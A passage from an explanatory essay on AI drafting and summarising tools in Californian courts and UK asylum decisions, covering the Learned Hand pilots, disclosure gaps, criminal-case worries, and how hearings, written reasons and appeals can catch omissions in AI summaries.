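Two Californian courts, in Riverside and Los Angeles, are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that can draft orders and research memos as well as summarise. It uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The news outlet CalMatters reports that Riverside has a $10,000 agreement, and that the court's civil and probate attorneys mainly use the tool to draft memos that help judges decide. Los Angeles began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000 that includes plans to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases.

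Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company, argues that courts can't hire people fast enough to keep up with their caseloads. He accepts that his tool may be biased but says people can test it, which he considers an advantage over human judges. It is an advantage if someone runs the tests and publishes the results. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots. The Los Angeles court would not describe in detail how it would decide whether to extend the tool to criminal and family cases.

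The court says it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided. Such tests cannot harm anyone, but the contract also allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the tool. Their policies require disclosure only if AI writes an entire document, so a judge who edited an AI draft or relied on an AI memo would not have to tell anyone.

Critics are most worried about criminal cases. The contract covers motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, fears that an error could wrongly send someone to prison or let someone off. Two senior judges told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was based on racial bias. Another judge who heard them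 worried that courts would get "stuck to that initial analysis", an effect known as anchoring. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a public defender, doubts that AI could recognise the racial meanings of words in these cases. The court and Klapper deny any plan to use the tool this way, though the contract permits it.

### What a hearing adds

Judges have some protections against a bad summary that an official deciding on paper may lack. At a hearing, the judge can ask the applicant why she gave two different dates, and her lawyer can point to the relevant page. The Home Office can respond, and the judge can check the transcript before deciding. A hearing is often a better check than any review by the judge alone, because the people in the room know what the summary left out.

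It works only if the judge raises the point. If she reads about the conflicting dates, says nothing at the hearing and later disbelieves the applicant because of them, nobody can correct her unless the applicant or the applicant's lawyer happens to mention the dates.

A judge must also give reasons, which make some omissions visible. If the reasons mention the two dates but not the calendar, the applicant can see what went wrong and may be able to appeal. However, the First-tier Tribunal doesn't routinely publish its asylum decisions, so researchers can't easily check whether judges who use Copilot overlook more evidence.

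Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes, though a further appeal from the First-tier Tribunal needs permission and must concern an error of law. Knowing that AI was involved may not help the applicant much. Felsky and Eltis cite a 2023 ruling by Canada's Federal Court on an immigration decision made with input from AI. The court held that what matters is whether the decision is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". On that approach, the applicant has to show how the missing page affected the decision.

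An asylum official's decisions lack only some of these safeguards. She gives reasons in the refusal letter, and the applicant can usually appeal. The main gap is that the applicant has no chance to respond to the official's doubts between the summary and the decision. The interview doesn't provide one, because the tool writes the summary afterwards. Sending the applicant the summary before the decision, or just a short list of the points that might lead to a refusal, would fill much of this gap without a hearing.

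The people at risk when the DBS wrongly closes a referral have none of these protections, and some court decisions come with few of them. A prisoner files a Racial Justice Act petition directly with the court, and gets a lawyer and an evidentiary hearing only later, if the court finds that the case has merit. If a tool drafted a denial at that early stage, the judge would be deciding from documents alone, much as an official does.

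AI may also summarise the asylum applicant's case for both the official and the judge. The official reads a summary from ACS and refuses the claim, and Copilot then summarises the appeal bundle, including the refusal letter, for the judge. The appeal separately checks the official's decision only if the judge reads page 42 or someone mentions it at the hearing.
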